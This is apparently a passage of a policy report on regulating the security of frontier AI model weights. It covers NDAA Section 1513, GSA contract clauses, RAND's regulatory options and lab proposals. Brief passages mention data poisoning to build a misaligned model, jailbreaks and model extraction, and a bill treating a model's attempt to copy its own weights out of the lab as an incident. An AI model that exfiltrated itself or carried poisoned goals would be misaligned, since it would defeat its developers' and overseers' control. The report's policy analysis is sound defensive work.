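Both sides have a point. The law does not require a license, but the June letter showed that the government could stop a release within hours and give its reasons later. A cautious company will therefore ask the government before releasing a model, with fewer protections than a formal license applicant would have. As of Conner's October article, the administration had not published the framework. Five Democratic senators had written in August to ask who would decide which models were dangerous and how a developer could appeal.

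This arrangement does little for the security of model weights. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the access that developers give the government, and it does not require a lab to protect the copies it keeps. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is more positive about the benchmark, describing it as a foundation that a workable mandatory system would need. If Congress later required strong security for the most dangerous models, the NSA's benchmark could help identify those with dangerous hacking abilities, though not those that could help build biological weapons.

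### What happened when the electric grid's rules became mandatory

The American electricity industry relied on cooperation for almost four decades. After a blackout in 1965 left about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada without power, utilities set up a council to write common reliability standards. The council could not punish anyone who ignored them. By the late 1990s it was asking Congress to make the standards mandatory, but the bills failed.

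On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. An alarm system at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, so its operators didn't realize how serious the problem was. The outage spread across eight states and Ontario and cut off power to about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy and the regional organization overseeing it had violated several of the industry's voluntary reliability standards. Their first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

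Congress made reliability standards for the electric grid mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The industry's organization still drafts the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must approve them and can send them back. A utility can face a fine of more than $1 million a day for each violation. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the 2003 blackout, and the commission approved a full set of cybersecurity standards in 2008.

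This history is fairly strong evidence against relying on voluntary rules alone for AI labs. Utilities had more reason to cooperate than labs do, since they depended on one another and most did not compete for the same customers, but some still neglected the standards.

Purchasing rules would not have protected the electric grid either. Federal agencies buy electricity almost everywhere, but a careless utility could bring down the network whether or not it had a federal customer. Similarly, a lab with a dangerous model poses a risk even if it sells nothing to the government. Binding that lab would take a statute, because it has no government contract that could impose security requirements.

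The power grid also shows how long a statute can take. Congress acted only after a blackout that tens of millions of people experienced. A theft of model weights could stay secret, so it might never create the same pressure to legislate. Waiting four years for a complete statute would also leave several generations of models without mandatory protection, which is a good reason to use contracts and export licenses in the meantime.

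Mandatory rules did not end blackouts either. In September 2011, a failure that began in Arizona cut power to about 2.7 million customers there and in southern California and Mexico. This time regulators could penalize companies as well as recommend improvements. After they investigated the companies involved, one California utility, the Imperial Irrigation District, agreed to a $12 million penalty, most of which it had to spend on making its system more reliable.

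## Section 1513: the Pentagon's mandate to write security rules for AI suppliers

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, orders the defense secretary to write security standards for the AI the department buys and to use its contracts to make suppliers follow them. It is the only enacted American law that applies the CMMC model to AI. Friedman (2025) reports in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* that the idea was already in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill in July 2025, which also ordered a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC.

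### What the framework has to protect

CMMC protects the government's information, so it normally doesn't cover a lab's own model weights, which Section 1513 explicitly includes. The section covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it, according to the text reproduced in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Those components include the weights, the source code, the details of the algorithms and methods, the data used in development, and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy.

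Model weights and training data need different kinds of protection. A lab has to keep its weights secret, but much of its training data may come from the public internet, so the concern with that data is whether someone has altered it.

The Pentagon's framework must address counterfeit parts and poisoned data in the supply chain, deliberate tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It must also cover training, continuous monitoring, incident reporting and insider threats, though the wording on insider threats refers to the Defense Department's workforce, not the lab's employees. The list of required topics isn't exhaustive, so the Pentagon could add the lab's employees, and it would be hard to write sensible rules against theft without covering them.

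The law requires physical security standards as well as cybersecurity ones, but it doesn't specify any. The Pentagon could settle for the locks and visitor logs of CMMC Level 2, or it could borrow from its rules for classified facilities, as the draft SL5 standard does.

### How strict the rules have to be

Section 1513 requires security for AI systems in proportion to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with them. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest attackers most. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems," a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, military command and classified information.

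That standard is demanding but loose, because security varies a good deal within the category. At the upper end, it could approach what RAND calls for at SL5. CMMC Level 3 falls well short of that.

The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing risks to national security and to the department, and to consider the effects on the country's technological leadership. The Pentagon must tailor the contract rules narrowly to the technology and to what each supplier does with it, so a company that only stores a model might have fewer duties than one that trains it.

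The framework must contain a very strict top tier, but the Pentagon could use the cost-benefit test to place hardly any suppliers in it. The law sets no capability threshold above which the top tier is compulsory.

*The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), predicts that the department will lean toward speed. It cites a January 9, 2026, strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment." In June, a presidential memorandum also gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing processes to bring in the most advanced models quickly.

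A military that waits years for a perfectly protected model may fall behind rivals that don't wait. This is a reasonable argument for deploying a model quickly, but a weaker one for leaving its weights exposed to those rivals.

### Would it apply to a lab that sells a finished model?

Section 1513 covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host a covered system under a contract or other agreement with the department. "Other agreement" matters because the Pentagon often buys new technology through deals outside the ordinary purchasing rules. Unlike CMMC, Section 1513 does not exempt contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products.

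A lab can therefore come under the law without building anything specifically for the military. Whether it does depends on how the Pentagon gets the model.

| How the Pentagon gets the model | Does Section 1513 apply to the lab? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trains or adapts a model under a Pentagon contract | Yes | It develops the system under the contract |
| The lab runs its commercial model for the Pentagon | Almost certainly | It deploys and hosts the system |
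| The lab delivers a finished model, and the Pentagon runs it | Unclear | Delivery may or may not count as deployment |
| A cloud company sells the Pentagon access to the lab's model | Not directly | The cloud company holds the contract, so the rules would have to pass the duties on |
| The Pentagon downloads weights that the lab has published | No | There is no agreement with the lab |

Even if the law applies to a lab, it is less certain that the rules would protect the copy of the weights on the lab's training cluster. The definition covers the weights and everything else involved in development, which supports including that copy, as does the instruction to consider the national security and foreign policy risks of theft. But the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from *using* AI, and another passage refers to the security of the department's own systems.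 A lab's lawyers would also cite the requirement that the rules be narrowly tailored.

On balance, the text allows the Pentagon to cover the training cluster but doesn't clearly require it to. The Pentagon's legal position is still stronger than it would be under a general power to buy efficiently, because Congress has expressly told it to consider theft.

Section 1513 doesn't cover models the Pentagon hasn't acquired, and a lab that sells nothing to the Pentagon has no duties under it. If a lab sells last year's model to the military and keeps a much more capable one for its own researchers, the section covers only the older model. The two models might share a cluster and a security team, though, so rules for the older one would probably protect the newer one to some extent.

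Section 6601 of the same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*. The agency is to share the guidance with private companies, apparently whether or not they sell to the government, which would give it a wider reach than Section 1513. Companies don't have to follow the guidance.

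### Where the published readings differ

The law firms and researchers who analyzed Section 1513 around the time it passed expected its influence to spread in different ways. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) emphasized the Pentagon's buying power, which could make its standards the norm even for companies that don't work with it. That is plausible for ordinary software suppliers, but less so for frontier labs, which get most of their money elsewhere and would have little reason to apply an expensive military standard to products the military doesn't buy.

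*AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, predicted that the rules would instead spread through subcontracts deep into the supply chain, whatever a company's size, and that a false statement of compliance would expose a company to False Claims Act cases. Section 1513 itself mentions only companies with their own agreements with the department. But CMMC already applies to subcontractors, so rules modeled on it could well do the same, which would affect a lab whose model reaches the Pentagon through a cloud company.

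Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, was more concerned about attackers tampering with a model than stealing it. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), written days before the act became law, Apollo warned that an insider could deliberately build a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its users intend. An outsider might cause the same problem by poisoning the training data. Apollo argued that in a military setting, this could lead to a loss of control over the system.

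That reading fits the section's wording on tampering and poisoned data. It wouldn't clearly cover a model that became misaligned by accident. Section 1533, which requires a common way of assessing the department's AI models, looks better suited to that problem, but the assessment framework isn't due until June 2027.

### Deadlines, and what has appeared so far

The only firm date in Section 1513 is June 16, 2026, the end of a 180-day period within which the Pentagon had to update the congressional defense committees on its progress. The framework must contain a plan with timelines, milestones, funding and measures of success, but the Pentagon chooses the timelines, and the law sets no due date for the framework itself.

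Section 1512 is stricter about dates but deals mainly with the department's own practices. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it gave the Pentagon the same 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. The policy must address model tampering, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and model extraction (reconstructing a model, for instance from its answers). A report on gaps in current practice was due by August 31, 2026, and could help whoever writes the rules for suppliers.

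By early December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently published no draft framework, progress update or proposed contract rule under Section 1513. The update goes to congressional committees, so the Pentagon may have delivered it on time without the public knowing. Basumallik and colleagues urged Congress to examine the update closely and to check that the department had done the cost-benefit analysis properly.

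Changes to defense purchasing rules can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Two to four years would put the AI rules between late 2027 and late 2029. CMMC took nearly six years to get from the fiscal 2020 act into contracts, and at that pace the AI rules would arrive in late 2031.

The Pentagon could act faster than it would by writing a formal rule, because Section 1513 requires it to amend the purchasing rules "or take other similar action." *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on October 23, 2026, that the department's head of contracting policy had sent purchasing leaders a memo on buying AI. The memo supported the president's directives that the government's AI be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The department evidently did not have to wait for a formal rule to instruct its buyers about AI.

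### Building on a suspended program

Congress told the Pentagon to design the AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing programs, including CMMC. Freshfields took this as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to abandon CMMC. Seven months after the act became law, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's third-party and Level 3 assessments and began a review that could still end in the program's cancellation.

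The Pentagon must still carry out Section 1513 despite the suspension, but officials now have a reason to wait, since they would be adding AI requirements to a program that may soon change. Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* reports that Section 866 of the defense bill also required the department to standardize its cybersecurity requirements by June 2026, cut the number of rules specific to individual contracts, and centralize approval of new ones. Separate rules for AI suppliers would have to go through that process.

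If the Pentagon implemented Section 1513 under CMMC's current arrangements, AI labs would assess themselves. A company official would affirm that the lab's protection resembled that of a national security system, and usually no outsider would check. The False Claims Act would discourage lies, but an honest official could easily be wrong about whether the lab could stop a foreign intelligence service.

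Restoring the audits wouldn't be enough either, because CMMC's assessment boundary could still leave out a lab's training cluster. The Pentagon would have to redraw that boundary, and the list of components in Section 1513 would be a better starting point.

Section 1513 doesn't require the Pentagon to use CMMC if doing so isn't feasible. The Pentagon could instead write a separate clause for AI suppliers, drawing on the same NIST publications, and send its own assessors.

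### Related proposals for 2027

The next defense act may add to these duties. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text for fiscal 2027 on December 8, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Section 234 of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provides for a pilot program on automated data security tools for AI systems. Such tools typically find where an organization keeps sensitive data and who can access it. A House draft from May had proposed one program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, and another to speed up the deployment of new models.

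Other proposals deal more directly with the labs' insiders. In June, Representative Ronny Jackson offered an amendment that would have the Pentagon advise its AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting spies, though contractors would not have to take the advice (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

A Senate bill announced in October would combine voluntary guidance with compulsory reporting. The bill, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to tell the department who has access to their model weights, certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within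 72 hours of discovering it. Banks has said he worked on legislation in the annual defense bill on insider-threat reporting for AI contractors, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

Unlike California's law, the bill would require a report even if a theft of weights hurt nobody. It would also give the Pentagon facts for writing the Section 1513 framework. But knowing who can copy a model doesn't reduce how many people can. The $100 million threshold could also leave out a small company with a very capable model, whereas Section 1513 has no minimum contract size.

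Gillibrand's broader bill from June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), avoids the uncertainty about finished models because its definition of a relevant contract includes simply providing a model to the department. The bill also counts any attempt by a model to copy its own weights out of the lab as an incident, a possibility that Section 1513 doesn't mention.

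### The civilian clause

GSA, the civilian purchasing agency that runs FedRAMP, has produced draft contract language faster than the Pentagon. Its first draft, issued on March 6, 2026, would have set requirements for where AI systems came from, how contractors used data and how they handled model changes. It would also have overridden a company's commercial license terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

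GSA proposed a revised clause on June 17 under a narrower title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data Within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems." According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency dropped the government's license to use a contractor's system for any lawful government purpose. The revision also protected trade secrets from the documentation requirements and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could end a contract for cause.

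GSA's revised clause would apply whenever a contractor used a large language model to process government data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that contractors would have to pass the clause's requirements down to the model's developer, even if the developer had no contract with the government. A lab that sold only through a cloud company would therefore have duties under the clause. Whether it had duties under Section 1513 would depend on how the Pentagon wrote its rules.

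But the clause, like FedRAMP, is meant to protect the government's data, whereas Section 1513 covers the model itself. A lab could meet the clause's requirements and still guard its weights poorly.

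## Which elements could carry over to frontier AI developers

Section 1513 covers model weights, but only at labs that do business with the Pentagon. The 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues sketches broader ways to regulate AI developers' security, using parts of older regimes such as FedRAMP. Since then, two leading labs and several outside researchers have published their own designs.

### RAND's four options

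The strictest option, SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress. It would give regulatory powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that now tests AI models by agreement with their developers. Developers would register their models and report how much computing power they used for training, which would determine their tier.

| Tier | Calculations used in training | Main duties |
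|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | A plan for stopping state attackers, regular audits, penetration tests by government hackers |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A plan for meeting a fixed baseline, yearly audits |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration, the fixed baseline, self-certification |

The fixed baseline would roughly match SL3, and the extra goals for Tier 1 would correspond to SL3 and SL4. Every lab would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It would also send the regulator a summary of smaller incidents each quarter, with figures on how quickly it detects and responds to intruders. Inspectors would visit labs, interview staff and compare each security plan with what they found.

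A lab that failed an audit would first receive a list of repairs, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. It would face a fine only if it missed the deadline. The suggested fines start at $100,000 for problems such as late reports. For a systemic failure or willful negligence, they start at $10 million, plus, for instance, $5 million for each day the problem continues. If a lab left such a violation open for 30 days, it would owe:

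$10 million + (30 × $5 million) = $160 million

That is under 1% of the $17 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. The regulator could also halt training after repeated or severe violations, which would be a heavier penalty. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing would waste about $820 million if all its machines stood idle for 30 days.

Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a lab's total fines at, for example, 2% of its annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the cap would be about $1.4 billion, and the daily fines would take about nine months to reach it. For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, the cap would be only $400,000, even if its model were just as dangerous.

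SecureAI, the second option, would extend FedRAMP to developers whose models federal agencies use. A White House memorandum and a new purchasing clause would create it without a new law. A developer would write a security plan, hire an accredited assessor and receive an authorization that might last two years. Unlike FedRAMP, SecureAI would examine how the developer protects a model during development, so it could cover the training cluster.

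SecureAI's top tier is stricter than SAFE-AI's. A lab whose model handled Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, which RAND judged unachievable in 2024. But a lab could avoid that tier by selling only for less sensitive uses.

The third option is an industry consortium called FASSO. Labs would write the standards together, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. It could withdraw a lab's certificate and publish the reasons, which would matter only if customers or investors cared about the certificate. The best argument for FASSO is that the labs' engineers may know which measures stop the most attacks for the money, while an outside regulator might insist on difficult measures that add little security.

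The last option is voluntary cooperation. The government would develop technical standards with the industry, share intelligence about attackers, test labs' defenses and help vet their employees. One precedent for such vetting is a program that checked people seeking access to chemical plants against a terrorism watchlist and found at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. But only US citizens can get a full security clearance, and AI labs rely heavily on researchers from abroad. A more limited background check might cover these researchers, but the government would need new legal authority to carry it out.

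The study rates the options as follows.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success at limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are informed guesses. The researchers studied existing American regimes (the text counts seven, but a table lists eight) and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025. They spoke with few current lab employees, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration was taking office. The interviews mainly covered which security measures labs found difficult and how the government could help, so they support the voluntary option more directly than the other three, which rest mostly on the case studies.

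### Rival proposals

In June 2026, two companies that such rules would bind published their own proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, and to hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI would certify private firms to conduct further technical assessments, including assessments of model security. CAISI itself would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block their release, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

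The framework from Anthropic (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would need a security program for their whole development environment and would have testers regularly attack that environment. They would tell the government what kinds of weaknesses the testers found and whether the developers had fixed them. They would have 15 days to report a theft of weights, compared with 72 hours under SAFE-AI.

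Neither company's proposal sets a minimum level of protection or specifies which attackers a lab must be able to stop. A regulator would have to settle both before it could tell whether a lab complied.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, drew more criticism than its framework. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Poor security alone around a dangerous model might never meet that test. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked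 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Other proposals would start with milder measures. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST and CAISI write voluntary standards that cover secret changes to a model as well as theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require labs to tell the government how they protect their weights, then add stricter and more specific rules as models become more dangerous. This order makes sense for a regulator that knows little about the labs. But a secure data center takes years to build, so a lab that waited for the strict rules before starting to build one would be late.

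### Tiered baselines

Tiers carry over well, because a model that can only summarize documents doesn't need the same protection as one that can help build a weapon. A regulator could also reuse much of the existing text. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND's levels already build on NIST's standards. But the regulator would have to add the protections against state attackers that those standards lack, and apply the requirements to every copy of the weights.

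The basis for the tiers would also have to change. CMMC and FedRAMP sort systems by the sensitivity of the government's information, which doesn't measure how dangerous a lab's own model is. SAFE-AI uses training compute, which is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year (an invented rate), a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train could be matched three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴. The later model would fall well inside Tier 2, which doesn't require planning for state attackers, though it could do as much harm. A small model trained on a larger one's answers could also be more capable than its own training compute suggests.

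SAFE-AI's lowest tier, by contrast, has no lower limit, so even the developer of a tiny general-purpose model would have to register it and meet a baseline close to SL3.

Capability tests would be a better basis than compute for assigning a tier, but by the time they show that a model is dangerous, its weights have been on the training cluster for weeks or months. A lab knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so the best arrangement is probably to set a provisional tier from planned compute and let test results raise or lower it. According to Anthropic's framework, a capability threshold may also become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. The framework's revenue and spending criteria should not carry over to security rules, because they would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

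### Private assessors

Under both SecureAI and FASSO, companies would still hire and pay their own assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes a more rigorous form of third-party assessment for leading AI companies. The Pentagon needed private firms to check tens of thousands of contractors, but a regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to check.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the OpenAI plan of the same name, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and argues that government examiners might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry. The cost supports using government examiners. Assigning 20 examiners to each of five labs, at $400,000 per examiner, would cost $40 million a year, compared with the about $100 million a year that Khan estimates a House draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan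 would give CAISI for all its work. Labs could also cover the cost through fees, as DORA's designated suppliers do.

Finding those 100 people would be harder than paying for them. Few experts can judge whether a training cluster would withstand a foreign intelligence service, and many of them work for the labs, large technology companies or intelligence agencies. Khan expects any credible government evaluator to need people from the labs, and recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for people who move between the labs and the evaluator. Faster hiring wouldn't close the pay gap between government and industry, but using private assessment firms wouldn't solve the shortage either, because they would have to recruit from the same small group.

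Private assessors could still handle routine work, such as confirming that every account uses multifactor authentication, and could do more of it if the number of covered companies grew. But the regulator should choose them, so that a lab can't look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators, assigning highly rated ones to developers at random and paying them from a common industry fund. Its proposal is for evaluators who assess how dangerous a model is, but it would also suit security assessors.

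### Automated evidence

The automated checks in FedRAMP 20x would suit an AI lab because the most important facts about its security can change daily. Every hour, software could count the people who can copy the model weights, list the machines that store them and measure how much data has left those machines. SAFE-AI's quarterly figures would be far too slow to show that a lab had given 200 more engineers access to the weights for a product launch.

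FedRAMP lets a provider write its own checks, and this would have to change for the top tier. A skilled intruder who controls a computer can make it falsely report that nothing is wrong. The regulator would therefore need some measurements from separate hardware that the lab's ordinary administrators can't alter, such as a device that limits and records outgoing data. Examiners should also search for copies of the weights that are missing from the lab's inventory.

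FedRAMP shares its assessment results with many agencies. Sharing a lab's access records that widely would be risky, because a spy who obtained them could use them to decide whom to bribe. Examiners could read the records on the lab's premises instead of collecting them in a government database.

### Direct supervision

DORA's direct oversight is a better model for AI labs than a three-year certificate. A permanent team could get to know a lab's network and learn about a new cluster while the lab was still planning it. It could also ask awkward questions without worrying about losing a client.

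A security regulator for frontier AI would need to replace DORA's criteria for choosing which companies to oversee. European authorities use those criteria to identify suppliers whose failure would disrupt banks. The regulator would need to identify developers whose models would be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if those developers have no customers.

The overseers would also need the power to give binding orders, which Britain's financial regulators have. DORA's method of putting pressure on customers would cost a lab money but leave its weights on the same poorly protected machines.

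### Intelligence-led attack tests

Attack tests probably deserve the largest share of a regulator's effort because they show most directly whether a lab could stop a capable thief. DORA's basic method, a long attack on live systems without the defenders' knowledge, would carry over.

Testers at a lab would try to steal the weights rather than disrupt a service. They could target a dummy file of the same size, so that the test didn't create another copy of the model. They would also need more time and better intelligence than most private testers have. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months, but hackers from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, once spent eight months assessing a single federal agency. Some government testers can also imitate methods they know only from classified reports. DORA's three-year interval would be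 too long for companies that may replace much of their computing equipment in that time, so a yearly test would make more sense.

Government testers are scarce, however. The Pentagon has trouble keeping them, and CISA's team lost staff in early 2025. Labs may also be reluctant to let them in, because a test could expose trade secrets, interrupt work or reveal problems that lead to penalties. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the testers work openly with the lab's defenders. These exercises would build trust and fix some weaknesses, but they wouldn't show whether the defenders could detect a real intruder. Anthropic supports trials of government-run tests as the field matures.

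### Fraud liability

Labs should face penalties for lying about their security whether or not they sell to the government. The False Claims Act can't do this alone, because it applies only when someone seeks government money or property, or tries to avoid paying what they owe the government. Congress would need to prohibit false statements to the regulator, as Anthropic's framework proposes.

The penalty calculation would also have to change. Triple damages are based on the government's financial loss, and the government may lose no money when a lab misstates how it protects its own property. A penalty based on the lab's revenue would be easier to calculate, and a large company would find it harder to ignore.

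The reward for whistleblowers is worth copying, since insiders raised most of the main cybersecurity cases against federal suppliers. SAFE-AI would protect employees who report violations but would not reward them. If the law gave an employee even 15% of the $160 million fine in the earlier example, the reward would be $24 million, enough to make up for a ruined career. The regulator would need a secure way to receive these reports, since they would describe weaknesses that a spy could use.

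Fraud liability would still leave an honest lab free to have poor security, so it could only support the other requirements.

### Loss of market access

Excluding companies from government contracts works when they depend on those contracts, but the largest labs don't. OpenAI has proposed that agencies stop using models without a recognized safety evaluation. This would put only modest pressure on a lab, and it concerns the dangers of a model more than the security of its weights.

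A ban on selling a model to anyone would be much more powerful. After Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, the Miami Herald warned investors that a regulator could now act against a finished product before a court had considered the case. But a regulator may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, especially if hospitals or government agencies rely on the model. The ban would also not protect the weights while it lasted.

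A better order would address the security weakness itself. A regulator could require a lab to delete unnecessary copies of its models, disconnect a cluster from the internet, or postpone its next large training run until it had fixed its security. The lab could keep selling its existing models from machines that had passed inspection. The regulator would reserve fines and a sales ban for labs that refused to comply.

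### The case against a mandatory regime

Mandatory rules might be out of date before they took effect. NIST usually develops standards through drafts and public comment, while the labs' methods change within months. Mitch and colleagues note that NIST has tried to speed up its AI work with early "zero drafts," but that rushing could make a poor method compulsory before anyone knows which works best. These risks are a good reason to specify results and test them, especially at the upper levels, where experts disagree about the right measures. They are a weaker reason to delay ordinary protections that experts already agree on, such as multifactor authentication.

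The essay *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation for now while the government builds up the information, skills and legal powers it would need to regulate well later. For model security, that could mean hiring examiners and running voluntary tests before Congress decides on fines. However, if a model's weights are stolen in the meantime, a later law can't get them back.

A strict law may also be politically infeasible. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025, who grew more skeptical of most legal measures as the survey went on. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state proposals for regulating frontier models have not succeeded, while more moderate ones have become law. People who want better security might therefore achieve more by supporting a modest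 bill.

Competition with China is the most common objection. If American labs have to slow down and Chinese ones don't, the Americans lose some of their lead. But they could also lose it through theft. Suppose a lab is eight months ahead, the rules cost it one month, and a theft would wipe out its whole lead. If the rules cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%, its expected lead rises slightly:

without the rules: 0.80 × 8 = 6.4 months
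with the rules: 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 months

If the chance of theft was only 10% before the rules and they cut it to 2.5%, the expected lead falls from 7.2 months to about 6.8. People may therefore disagree about the rules because they disagree about how likely theft is, and there is little public evidence on that. The calculation also leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to the public, and counting it would favor stricter rules.

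SAFE-AI would collect the labs' security plans, network scans and test results in one Commerce Department office, so anyone who broke into that office could learn the weaknesses of every leading lab at once. This objection is realistic and deserves more attention than it usually gets, since the hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 read the commerce secretary's messages. SAFE-AI's yearly public report would leave out the labs' names, but there are only about five labs, so readers could often guess which lab was which.

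The regulator could reduce this risk by leaving detailed plans at the labs and keeping only brief findings on an isolated network. It would still need enough of a record to justify a fine in court.

Government officials who can inspect a lab and halt its training could use those powers to punish it in an unrelated dispute, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes that fear hard to dismiss. Anthropic proposes letting an agency block dangerous models, but suggests limits on that power. The agency would have to seek penalties through a court, act only on a fixed list of violations and treat equally capable models alike. The same limits would suit a security regulator, except that examiners who found an intruder copying the weights would need the power to order the lab to disconnect its machines immediately. A court could review the order afterward.
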